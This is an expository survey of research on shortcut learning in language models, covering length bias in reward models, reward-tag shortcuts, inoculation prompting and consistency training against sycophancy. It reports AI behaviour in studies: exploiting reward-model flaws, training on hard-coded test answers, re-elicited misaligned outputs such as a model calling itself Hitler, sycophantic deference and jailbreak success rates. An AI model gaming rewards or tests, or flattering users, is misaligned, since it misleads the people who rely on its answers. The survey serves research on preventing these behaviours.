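A model that is not allowed to answer from memory has to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. Whether that is a loss depends on whether a person then checks the claim, which takes extra time but means the claim doesn't go unchecked. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) treats abstention as handing the claim to another decision maker, so the relevant accuracy is that of the whole system. The study also withholds evidence from its models, but doesn't treat a verdict given without evidence as a clear error, because models are often right from memory. Deng and colleagues' sensitivity measure does penalise those verdicts.

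REAL's results on Climate-FEVER show why it matters how often a model abstains. Out of every 100 claims, the control got 85 right and, assuming it always gave a verdict, 15 wrong. REAL got 75 right, but the accuracy scores don't separate its abstentions from its wrong verdicts. If it abstained on 20 of the other 25 claims, it gave 10 fewer wrong verdicts than the control and 10 fewer right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong verdict does more harm than a right one does good. If it abstained on only 10, it gave as many wrong verdicts as the control and 10 fewer right ones.

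In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil and Serpedin (2026) broke scientific claims into smaller conditions, checked each against the evidence, and let six models abstain when their confidence was low. Accuracy differed only modestly between the models, but abstaining on the less certain claims substantially reduced errors on the claims they did answer.

Current models are bad at recognising when to abstain. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reviews research that found that small models abstain or make mistakes even when the evidence is sufficient, while large ones answer when it isn't. In a recent competition on real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

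Simply having documents to read may make a model less likely to abstain. When Bakke and Heggelund asked Llama 3.1 8B about 500 AVeriTeC claims without any evidence, it answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of them. The full system, which uses a model of the same size but also searches for documents, gave that answer for 2.4%. The two set-ups gave the same answer on only 31% of claims. Much of the difference may be legitimate, since the search often found something useful. But a system that almost never abstains will also give verdicts on claims its documents don't settle, and a user can't tell which those are from the verdict alone.

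## Shortcuts in the data used for alignment training

The data that developers use to train language models to be helpful and safe contain shortcuts much like those in SNLI and FEVER. In a common form of this training, people or other models choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If longer answers usually win, the reward model can learn to favour length, and the language model will learn to write longer answers.

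### Where the cues come from

The preferred answer in a pair is usually the longer one. In the test data for *ODIN* (2024), a method for removing length bias, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *RRM* that the longer answer was preferred in about 60% of 700,000 pairs. They point out that if this figure were 80%, a reward model could be 80% accurate just by counting words. Such a model would resemble a hypothesis-only classifier, since it could ignore the prompt. A reward model can also use bold type, bullet points and stock openings as shortcuts.

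Length can be a relevant cue, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. But raters can also favour an answer because it looks detailed or agrees with them.

Metadata can also provide cues. Training examples may include visible quality labels or reward model scores, which can predict the right answer even if every example is labelled correctly.

### A tag that always marks the right answer

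In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. The tag "(Reward: 5)" always followed the right option, and "(Reward: 0)" followed every other option. All the labels were correct, so a model could fit them by answering the questions, following the tag, or both.

When Jia and Wu moved the tag to a wrong option, models trained with tags chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without tags. When the questions had no tags, the models trained with them still averaged 72% to 78% accuracy, within 1.7 to 8.3 points of the models trained without them. A test without tags would therefore have given little sign of the problem.

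The nonsense tag "Florp" worked as well as "reward", so the word itself wasn't responsible. The habit also carried over to other labels. A Qwen3 model trained on reward tags followed a misplaced star rating 91% of the time and a misplaced quality label 80%.

Telling the models to ignore the tag didn't help. Qwen3 still followed a misleading tag on 97% of questions and Gemma on 100%, although Jia and Wu tried only one wording of the instruction. Adding such an instruction to every training example didn't help either. The tag still marked the right answer in all of those examples, so training never penalised a model for relying on it.

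Some of the tendency to follow misleading tags may have existed before the tagged training. A Qwen3 model fine-tuned only on general instructions followed them on 60% of questions. Jia and Wu suggest that training on untagged questions may suppress the tendency, which would make the difference between their untagged and tagged models look larger. They used artificial tags and didn't measure how often real training data contain anything similar.

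### Why a less reliable tag left accuracy higher

Jia and Wu then varied how often the tag was right during training. When it was wrong, it marked a random wrong option, but the label stayed correct. The table shows accuracy on questions without tags, for Qwen3 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and for all three models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in multiple-choice form:

| How often the tag was right in training | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
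|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.0% | 81–87% |
| 90% | – | 67–81% |
| 98% | – | 53–61% |
| 100% | 86.0% | 32–41% |

Making the tag less reliable also lowered the rate at which the model followed misleading tags on ARC-Challenge, from 95% to 5%. Weakening the cue improved both results, whereas doing so in NLI often lowers ordinary accuracy.

One reason is that Jia and Wu's test contains no tags, so learning to ignore them doesn't lower a model's score, whereas using the shortcut still raises scores on the ordinary NLI test. If the tags had stayed on the right options, the models trained with a perfect tag would probably have scored highest.

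The effect on training is probably also different. Once a model gives the tagged option a probability of 99%, the gradient on that option's score is only 0.01 if the tag is right, however little the model understands the question. If the tag is always right, the model therefore learns little from the questions. If the tag is wrong half the time, a model that follows it makes many errors and has to use the question to correct them. Making the tag less reliable therefore pushes the model to learn the task, while giving less weight to NLI examples that a shortcut can solve may remove useful training.

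Jia and Wu don't say what caused the fall on GSM8K, but this explanation fits another of their results. The Qwen3 model fine-tuned on general instructions scored 76% on untagged CommonsenseQA questions without training on any. The models may therefore have needed little further training for CommonsenseQA, but more to choose the answer to a maths problem without writing out the steps. The two experiments also used different formats and training settings, which could explain some of the difference.

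The tag was also easy to give up because, unlike the word "not" in a hypothesis, it was separate from the question.

### How a reward model learns from preferences

A reward model gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score r(*x*, *y*). In the standard method, the probability that the preferred answer *y*₁ beats the rejected answer *y*₂ is

P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = σ(r(*x*, *y*₁) − r(*x*, *y*₂))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, its probability of winning is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on which answer people chose, so the reward model can reduce it by rewarding length as well as quality.

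Researchers usually test reward models by counting how often they score the better answer higher. RewardBench does this for ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench also varies the style of the answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that in RM-Bench's easy pairs the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in its hard pairs the worse answer is. A reward model that relies on style will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

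### Separate scores for quality and length

The method in *ODIN* gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, the model adds the two scores to predict which answer people preferred. With only two possible outcomes, this is mathematically the same as combining two models in a product of experts. An additional loss keeps the length head from leaving its work to the quality head:

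|ρ(r_Q, *L*)| − ρ(r_L, *L*)

Here r_Q is the quality score, r_L is the length score, *L* is the answer's length and ρ is correlation. Minimising this loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards one. Developers then discard the length head and train the language model with the quality score alone.

The accuracy of the two reward models was:

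| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The overall loss was small, but judgment also improved only slightly. ODIN mainly exchanged errors on one kind of pair for errors on the other, so on a test with equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy would have risen only from 63.1% to 63.9%.

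The reward model also kept much of its preference for length. From the figures in the table, it must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the human raters. The correlation between its score and length was only −0.03, but that figure pools answers to different prompts, so it can be near zero even if the model tends to prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

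The language models trained with ODIN did improve. GPT-4 and eight student raters preferred these models' answers to answers of similar length from other models.

### Mismatched prompts and rewritten answers

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, adds pairs to the preference data in which one or both answers come from a different prompt. It labels the answer written for the prompt as the winner, or the pair as a tie if neither answer was. A long, neatly formatted answer that won its original comparison therefore loses to any answer written for the new prompt. This makes style a less useful predictor of the winner and forces the reward model to use the prompt.

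Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine mismatched prompts with counterfactual edits. In their method, CROME, Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also sees pairs of answers with an unrelated prompt, which it should score equally. If *d* is the difference between two scores, the loss for a tie is

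−½[log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*)]

This is smallest when *d* is zero, so any preference between the two off-topic answers raises it.

The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models built from Gemma-2-9B. The two groups used different preference data:

| Source | Training | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
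| | RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Ordinary | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| | RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| | CROME | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

RRM raised average accuracy in both experiments, but not in every category. In the first experiment, reasoning accuracy fell four points while safety improved. In the second, safety fell and reasoning improved slightly. Liu and colleagues suspect that style has less influence on maths and coding, so RRM might have less to correct there. Since reasoning improved in the second experiment, the loss seems to depend on the preference data too.

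Across six comparisons with different models and training methods, CROME was only 0.3 to 1.5 points less accurate on ordinary chat than a standard reward model, and its average was always higher. Some of the improvement may come from information about good answers in Gemini's edits rather than from removing a shortcut. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits, CROME still averaged 85.2%, compared with 80.6% for standard training.

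The language models also wrote shorter and better answers after training with RRM. On AlpacaEval-2, which compares their answers with GPT-4's, the average length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

### Replacing one bias with another

Simpler corrections adjust the scores of a finished reward model. One estimates how much the score depends on length and subtracts that amount. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), this reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in a strongly biased model.

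Such corrections can have the same tradeoff as debiasing in NLI. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that two existing corrections for length often lowered accuracy on pairs where length pointed to the right answer and raised it on the others. The paper compares this to the results of Utama and colleagues. Its method, which changes only neurons associated with a bias, maintained overall RewardBench accuracy and improved accuracy on pairs where length was misleading. But it made the reward model worse on the pairs meant to test a bias about paragraphs.

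In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on a reward corrected with a penalty for each token the model wrote. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer, fell from 56% to 41%, and the average confidence it expressed rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty neither lowered TriviaQA accuracy nor raised confidence.

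Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. The language model therefore relied less on length to earn reward and more on confidence. Similarly, the NLI models were less misled by word overlap after debiasing but relied more on misleading hypotheses. This shift doesn't fully explain the language model's lower accuracy, though. The penalty may also have removed words that helped the model reach or state the right answer.

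They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04, which looked like a success. But the correction had overshot. Among answers to the same prompt on AlpacaEval, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length bias.

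A fixed benchmark can't rule out such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same benchmark results are compatible with successful debiasing, over-correction or a shift to another bias, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. Their proof keeps the reward model and benchmark fixed and varies the language model trained on the reward. The language model's initial behavior determines which answers it tries, and therefore which flaws in the reward it exploits. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out over-correction or a shift to another bias.

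Tests that include only examples with misleading cues can also hide over-correction. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses the hard pairs from RM-Bench and a new set of pairs in which people preferred the shorter or plainer answer. RM-Bench's easy pairs would expose a reward model that had just learned to penalize length and formatting.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

All these remedies change the reward model or its data, whereas inoculation prompting changes the instructions the language model sees in training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt and leave it out when they test the model.

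One experiment trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The inoculation prompts described this pattern, for example by stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. Without a prompt, the model learned the shortcut and did badly on the test reviews, where the pattern was reversed. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, while prompts about food or shoe size did much worse.

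In another experiment, Qwen-2-7B learned programming from solutions that passed the one visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. The inoculation prompts told the model to write such code. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before this training, even though every training solution hard-coded the answer. It had presumably learned how to write Python and follow the task format without learning to hard-code answers by default.

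Wichers and colleagues explain the method with a simple equation. If *T* measures how strongly a model shows a trait, then after training with the inoculation prompt and testing without it,

*T* after training = *T* before training + *k* × (*T* in the training data − *T* that the prompt already produces)

The factor *k* measures how well the effect of training carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose an untrained model cheats at a level of 10 out of 100, the training data have a level of 90, and *k* is 1. Ordinary training raises the model to 90. If an inoculation prompt raises the untrained model to 80, training adds only 10, and the model ends at 20 without the prompt. If the prompt raises it to 90, training adds nothing, and the model stays at 10 without the prompt.

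The same equation applies to traits that developers want. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini was trained on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with a prompt asking for playfulness. The model didn't become more playful, but it didn't learn much empathy either. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the prompt had already produced some of the empathy that training was supposed to teach. When the training answers were playful and brief and the prompt asked for brevity, the model learned to be playful without becoming brief.

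### Comparison with a bias model

Inoculation prompting resembles a product of experts. The prompt accounts for the unwanted behaviour in the training data, as the bias model does for the shortcut, and developers leave it out at test time. This is only an analogy, since Wichers and colleagues don't mention bias models, but the two methods can fail in similar ways. A prompt that produces more of a trait than the training data contain can push the trait below its original level, as Wichers and colleagues observed in one case. An overconfident bias model causes a similar over-correction.

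The analogy fails because a bias model has its own parameters, whereas an inoculated model has to produce the unwanted behaviour itself during training. It may therefore do so again when a prompt resembles the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models never identified themselves as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time with the inoculation prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used an invented token to mark the training context, merely describing the setting as a sandbox raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0.21 to 0.38. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) concludes that the method makes a behaviour less common by default, but that the behaviour can still be elicited.

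*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small trained add-on, which is closer to a bias model and useful when no prompt reliably produces the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the prompt but leaves it out of some training examples, a method called stratified inoculation. This method left less of the unwanted trait than ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons, though three of the differences could be due to chance.

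*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares these methods with its own variant on a task about sports. The table shows how much of the unwanted trait leaked into ordinary answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much of the wanted trait the model retained:

| Training | Qwen, unwanted | Qwen, wanted | Gemma, unwanted | Gemma, wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.89 | 89.7% | 0.77 | 94.5% |
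| Ordinary inoculation | 0.29 | 19.3% | 0.19 | 14.3% |
| Inoculation adapter | 0.32 | 2.5% | 0.22 | 6.0% |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.14 | 96.2% | 0.12 | 77.0% |
| Neologism inoculation | 0.12 | 98.5% | 0.12 | 89.2% |

Ordinary inoculation and the adapter removed most of the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. The newer variants removed more of the unwanted trait and kept far more of the wanted one, so most of the loss on this task came from how the earlier methods worked. On a third model, OLMo, ordinary inoculation cut retention of the wanted trait from 49.5% to 25.8% without reducing the unwanted trait at all, while the neologism variant halved the unwanted trait and kept retention at 48.8%.

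## Training language models to ignore suggested answers

Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with or without a cue, such as a suggested answer. The target is the model's own behaviour without the cue, so developers can use this training even when they don't know the right answers. The method's four variants differ in what has to stay the same.

### Copying the answer given without the cue

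Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced the original method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). They had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer questions without a cue, then added a cue suggesting a random option and fine-tuned the model to give its original response anyway. They trained it on 10,000 of these examples, half with step-by-step reasoning, and 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities.

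To measure the effect of training, the researchers compared how often a model chose a particular wrong answer with and without a cue for it. For suggested answers, the kind of cue used in training, the difference fell from 23 percentage points to 3 (an 86% reduction). For eight other biases, such as worked examples with wrong labels, the average difference fell from 43 points to 27 (37%). Some of the reduction came from fine-tuning in general, since a control model trained on its own answers without any cues had differences of 16 points for suggested answers and 38 for the other biases.

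Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random so that the model's reasoning would be unrelated to the cue. If the cue had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid the suggested answer, much as debiased models over-corrected on PAWS. But a random suggestion is right no more often than a guess, so a model can't learn from this training data when to trust a user.

### Matching activations, attention or answer rates

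Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, match the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. For each layer *l* and each token *t* that follows the cue, they compare the activations on the cued prompt with those of the original model on the clean prompt:

loss = average over *t* and *l* of ‖h*ₜₗ*(cued) − h*ₜₗ*(clean)‖²

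They first tested the idea without training, by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed a cued question. This raised the rate at which it resisted the cue from 49% to 86%. Training the model to produce similar activations without the copying reduced sycophancy about as well as training on output tokens.

The side effects were clearer when Irpan and colleagues applied both methods to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. With output-token training, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 5.7% of the time, and the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. With activation training, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information may ignore too much.

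A third variant matches attention patterns. Each attention head in a language model determines how much the processing of one token draws on each earlier token. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compare each head's pattern with and without the cue and penalise the difference, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. On new questions, this reduced the effect of suggested answers to about 2% of its original size, averaged over five models. But Gupta and colleagues, who examined the code, report that the test reused wordings of the cue from the training data.

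The fourth variant matches only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many responses to each prompt and use reinforcement learning. Each response to the cued prompt earns a reward of

−(p_cued − p_clean)(*T* − p_cued)

Here p_cued and p_clean are the shares of responses that give the suggested answer with and without the cue, and *T* is 1 if this response gives it and 0 otherwise. If the shares are 40% and 5%, a response with the suggested answer earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns +0.14. Training therefore makes the suggested answer less common until the two shares match.

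Imran and colleagues developed rate matching because output-token training, in which a model learns to copy a whole response, also teaches it not to mention the cue. When models trained that way still followed a cue, they mentioned it less often than before. Their explanations became less faithful even where their answers depended less on cues. Rate matching mostly avoided this problem, although one of the two models mentioned the training cue less often. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for output-token training, but 256 sampled responses per question.

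### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Gupta and colleagues compared all four variants on the same data. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer, and had the models reply with just a letter. They wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and these matched 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored.

In the table, "trained cue" is how often a wrong suggestion made a model give the suggested answer to a question it otherwise got right. "Other cues" is the average for five kinds of cue that weren't in the training data:

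| Model | Training | Trained cue | Other cues | Accuracy without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| | Output tokens | 11.6% | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| | Activations | 24.1% | 47.9% | 46.8% |
| | Attention | 25.7% | 48.6% | 44.4% |
| | Answer rates | 9.1% | 28.2% | 45.8% |
| Llama | None | 55.5% | 42.1% | 55.1% |
| | Output tokens | 35.0% | 42.1% | 53.2% |
| | Activations | 23.6% | 32.6% | 54.8% |
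| | Attention | 27.4% | 34.8% | 54.0% |
| | Answer rates | 4.2% | 18.8% | 59.0% |

Every variant made the models follow the trained cue less often, but the effect on other cues was weaker, and output-token training had no effect on them in Llama. Rate matching looks best, though its result for Gemma is partly misleading because Gemma answered D to 54% of the questions without a cue. A model that favours D is less likely to give another letter when a user suggests it.

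Gemma with output-token training lost the most accuracy, 4.8 points. Giving up the cue probably explains little of this loss, because a control model trained on the same answers without any cues lost 8.2 points. One possible reason for the losses is that the training targets were Gemma's own answers, only 45% of which were correct. The loss was larger on MMLU, a separate test, where the score fell from 59.6% to 51.2% in a single run. Irpan and colleagues had trained the same model in a similar way without any loss on MMLU, so the details of the training seem to matter.

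Like Jia and Wu's questions without reward tags, these tests contain no cues, so they can't measure what a model loses by ignoring a helpful cue.

### Right suggestions lose their influence too

To measure that loss, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a cue both before and after training. They suggested the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in another, placing the cue before the answer options. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer:

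| Model | Training | Right suggestion, before | Right suggestion, after | Wrong suggestion, before | Wrong suggestion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Output tokens | 62% | 6% | 57% | 5% |
| | Activations | 66% | 9% | 58% | 4% |
| | Attention | 66% | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| | Answer rates | 61% | 11% | 56% | 4% |
| Llama | Output tokens | 63% | 24% | 57% | 17% |
| | Activations | 66% | 18% | 57% | 15% |
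| | Attention | 66% | 21% | 56% | 17% |
| | Answer rates | 58% | 5% | 56% | 5% |

All four variants reduced the influence of right and wrong suggestions by about the same amount, whereas a selective remedy would have kept the model following the right ones.

Whether this makes a model more accurate overall depends on how often users are right. For Llama with activation training, suppose accuracy without a cue is 55%. Before training, a right suggestion corrects 66% of the wrong answers, and a wrong one overturns about 39% of the right answers. After training, these rates are 18% and about 8%. If 60% of suggestions are right, regardless of whether the model would have been right, suggestions raise the original model's accuracy by

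0.45 × 0.6 × 0.66 − 0.55 × 0.4 × 0.39 = 9.2 points

The suggestions raise the trained model's accuracy by only 3.1 points, about six points less than they raise the original model's. If only 20% of suggestions are right, they lower the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and the trained model's by 1.9, so training prevents about nine points of loss. Training breaks even when about 44% of suggestions are right. That figure is approximate because the rates come from slightly different sets of questions.

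### Why training rewards ignoring right suggestions

A model can satisfy all four training objectives by ignoring every cue, right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a hard question 5% of the time without help and 60% of the time when a user suggests it. Rate matching pushes the 60% rate back towards 5%, just as it would if the suggestion were wrong.

Output-token training has the same problem, because the target is whatever the model answered without the suggestion. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, 239 of the 1,213 suggestions were right, but the target contradicted the right suggestion on 144 of these questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama. The other 80% of suggestions were wrong, so there was also little to gain from following them.

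Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the targets. One version used the correct labels to keep the model's answer if it was right, replace a wrong answer with the suggestion if the suggestion was right, and drop the remaining examples. After ordinary output-token training, Gemma had followed wrong suggestions 30 points less often and right ones 38 points less often, averaged over several positions of the cue. With the new targets, the drops were 23 and 24 points, so the training had a weaker effect but still reduced the following of right suggestions about as much as wrong ones.

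Better targets may not be enough, because the model must also distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones, even on questions it would get wrong without a suggestion. That may be too hard for a small model that replies with a single letter.

### Moving the cue

The training cues all came before the question, and the effect was much smaller when Gupta and colleagues moved them. The table shows the reduction in how often models followed wrong suggestions at each position. A negative number means that they followed them more often than before:

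| Model | Training | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Output tokens | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| | Activations | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| | Attention | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| | Answer rates | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama | Output tokens | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| | Activations | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
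| | Attention | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| | Answer rates | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

Rate matching on Llama was the only clear exception. Gemma's rate-matching results are again partly due to its preference for D. Under a stricter count that corrects for this preference, the reductions after the options were only 18% and 10%.

Among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often, activation training removed 82% of the effect of cues placed before the options, but only 17% for cues placed after them. The difference therefore isn't explained by the fact that cues after the options were stronger to begin with. New wordings placed before the options lost about as much influence as familiar ones, so position seems to matter more than phrasing.

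When Gupta and colleagues varied the cue's position in the data for output-token training, as Chua and colleagues had done in theirs, the reduction for cues at the end of the prompt rose to 93% for Gemma and 55% for Llama. But right suggestions still lost more influence than wrong ones, and Gemma's accuracy without a cue was 36.9%, 8.5 points below the original model's. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers could account for most of that loss, because the control trained without cues did almost as badly.

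### The same attention heads carry the remaining errors

Gupta and colleagues had previously identified a few attention heads through which a suggestion affects the model's answer. Some attend to the suggested letter, and others pass its effect on. To test whether training had removed this circuit, they examined the errors that suggestions still caused after training and reset those heads to the values they have without a suggestion. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

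The circuit therefore still works when a cue reaches it, much as a debiased BERT model can encode a shortcut without using it. For activation and attention training, most of the change was in earlier layers. When Gupta and colleagues copied the trained attention weights from one block of those layers into the original model, they reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement. Training may partly reduce how much of the cue reaches the circuit.

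Further training might reactivate a mechanism that remains in place. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each model briefly on harmless instructions, and cue following rose. But it also rose in models that had never had consistency training, from 49% to 59% for Gemma, so most of the increase in the consistency-trained models seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning.

### Pressure and evidence

It is debatable whether a model should follow an unsupported suggestion just because it is right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, because the model doesn't know which answer is correct. By this standard, a model can be right to reject a true but unsupported claim. But even an unsupported claim is some evidence if users are right more often than chance, and a model that ignores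 good evidence fails whether it is judged by the available support or by the correctness of its answer.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both kinds of change in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model's first answer was right, they said they thought a wrong answer was correct and asked whether the model was sure. When its first answer was wrong, they gave it evidence for the right one, such as a passage from Wikipedia.

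They then trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely than a rejected one. Some models learned only to keep right answers under pressure, some only to accept evidence, and some learned both. The table shows the changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, a fact verification dataset:

| Training | Gives in to pressure | Accepts a reference note | Accepts the same note as the user's claim | Accuracy on the first answer |
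|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 | 0.0 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 | +2.6 |

Training the model only to resist pressure made it much worse at using evidence. Training it both to resist pressure and to use evidence avoided this loss and kept most of the improvement under pressure.

The results were less clear elsewhere. Training against pressure succeeded in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, but in nine of those 12 the model became less willing to accept evidence in at least one of the two forms, sometimes by only a few points. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations. Three of those seven involved Qwen3-8B, which already rarely gave in to pressure and so had little room to improve.

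Ma and colleagues also found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same neurons and attention heads. That may explain why simple attempts to suppress one often weaken the other.

### Stubborn and deferential models

Shapira and colleagues found a similar connection between resisting users and resisting other sources. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's original answer. They attributed the claim either to the user or to a more credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. The original answer was right and the claim wrong on half the questions, and the reverse was true on the other half.

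Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and the credible source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it accepted at most 54% of the credible source's right claims, even assuming it rejected all the wrong ones. Sonnet 5's 98% rate means that it adopted at least 96% of that source's wrong claims.

Comparing models can't show that resistance to users causes resistance to other sources, since some models may be more confident in their original answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tried to reduce sycophancy within each model, using system prompts and, for open models, changes to internal activations. The prompts mentioned only the user, yet the models also adopted the credible source's answers less often. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

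The models followed a user's false claim about as often when only a private grader would see the answer, so a tendency to please the user doesn't fully explain their behavior. They were also somewhat selective, following a source more often when it was described as more accurate. It is difficult to train them to rely less on weak claims without also making them rely less on strong ones.

### Room to reason

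The connection may be weaker when a model can think before it answers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer:

| Model and questions | Longest reply | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
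| | 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| | 1,024 tokens | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 |
| | 1,024 tokens | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 |

Longer replies let the models correct many more mistakes, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. If *a* is the model's original accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

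(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

A challenge therefore helps when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B on ARC, that limit was 93.2%, and its original accuracy was 85.9%. For OLMo-2-7B on the same questions, the limit was 74.2% and its original accuracy was 76.6%, so the challenge lowered its accuracy slightly even with long replies.

Lee also looked for a signal common to both behaviours by training a classifier to predict, from a model's internal state just after the challenge, whether it would correct a wrong answer. The same classifier helped predict whether the model would abandon a right answer when replies were short, but with long replies it didn't improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence. The two behaviours therefore seem to have less in common once the model has finished reasoning.

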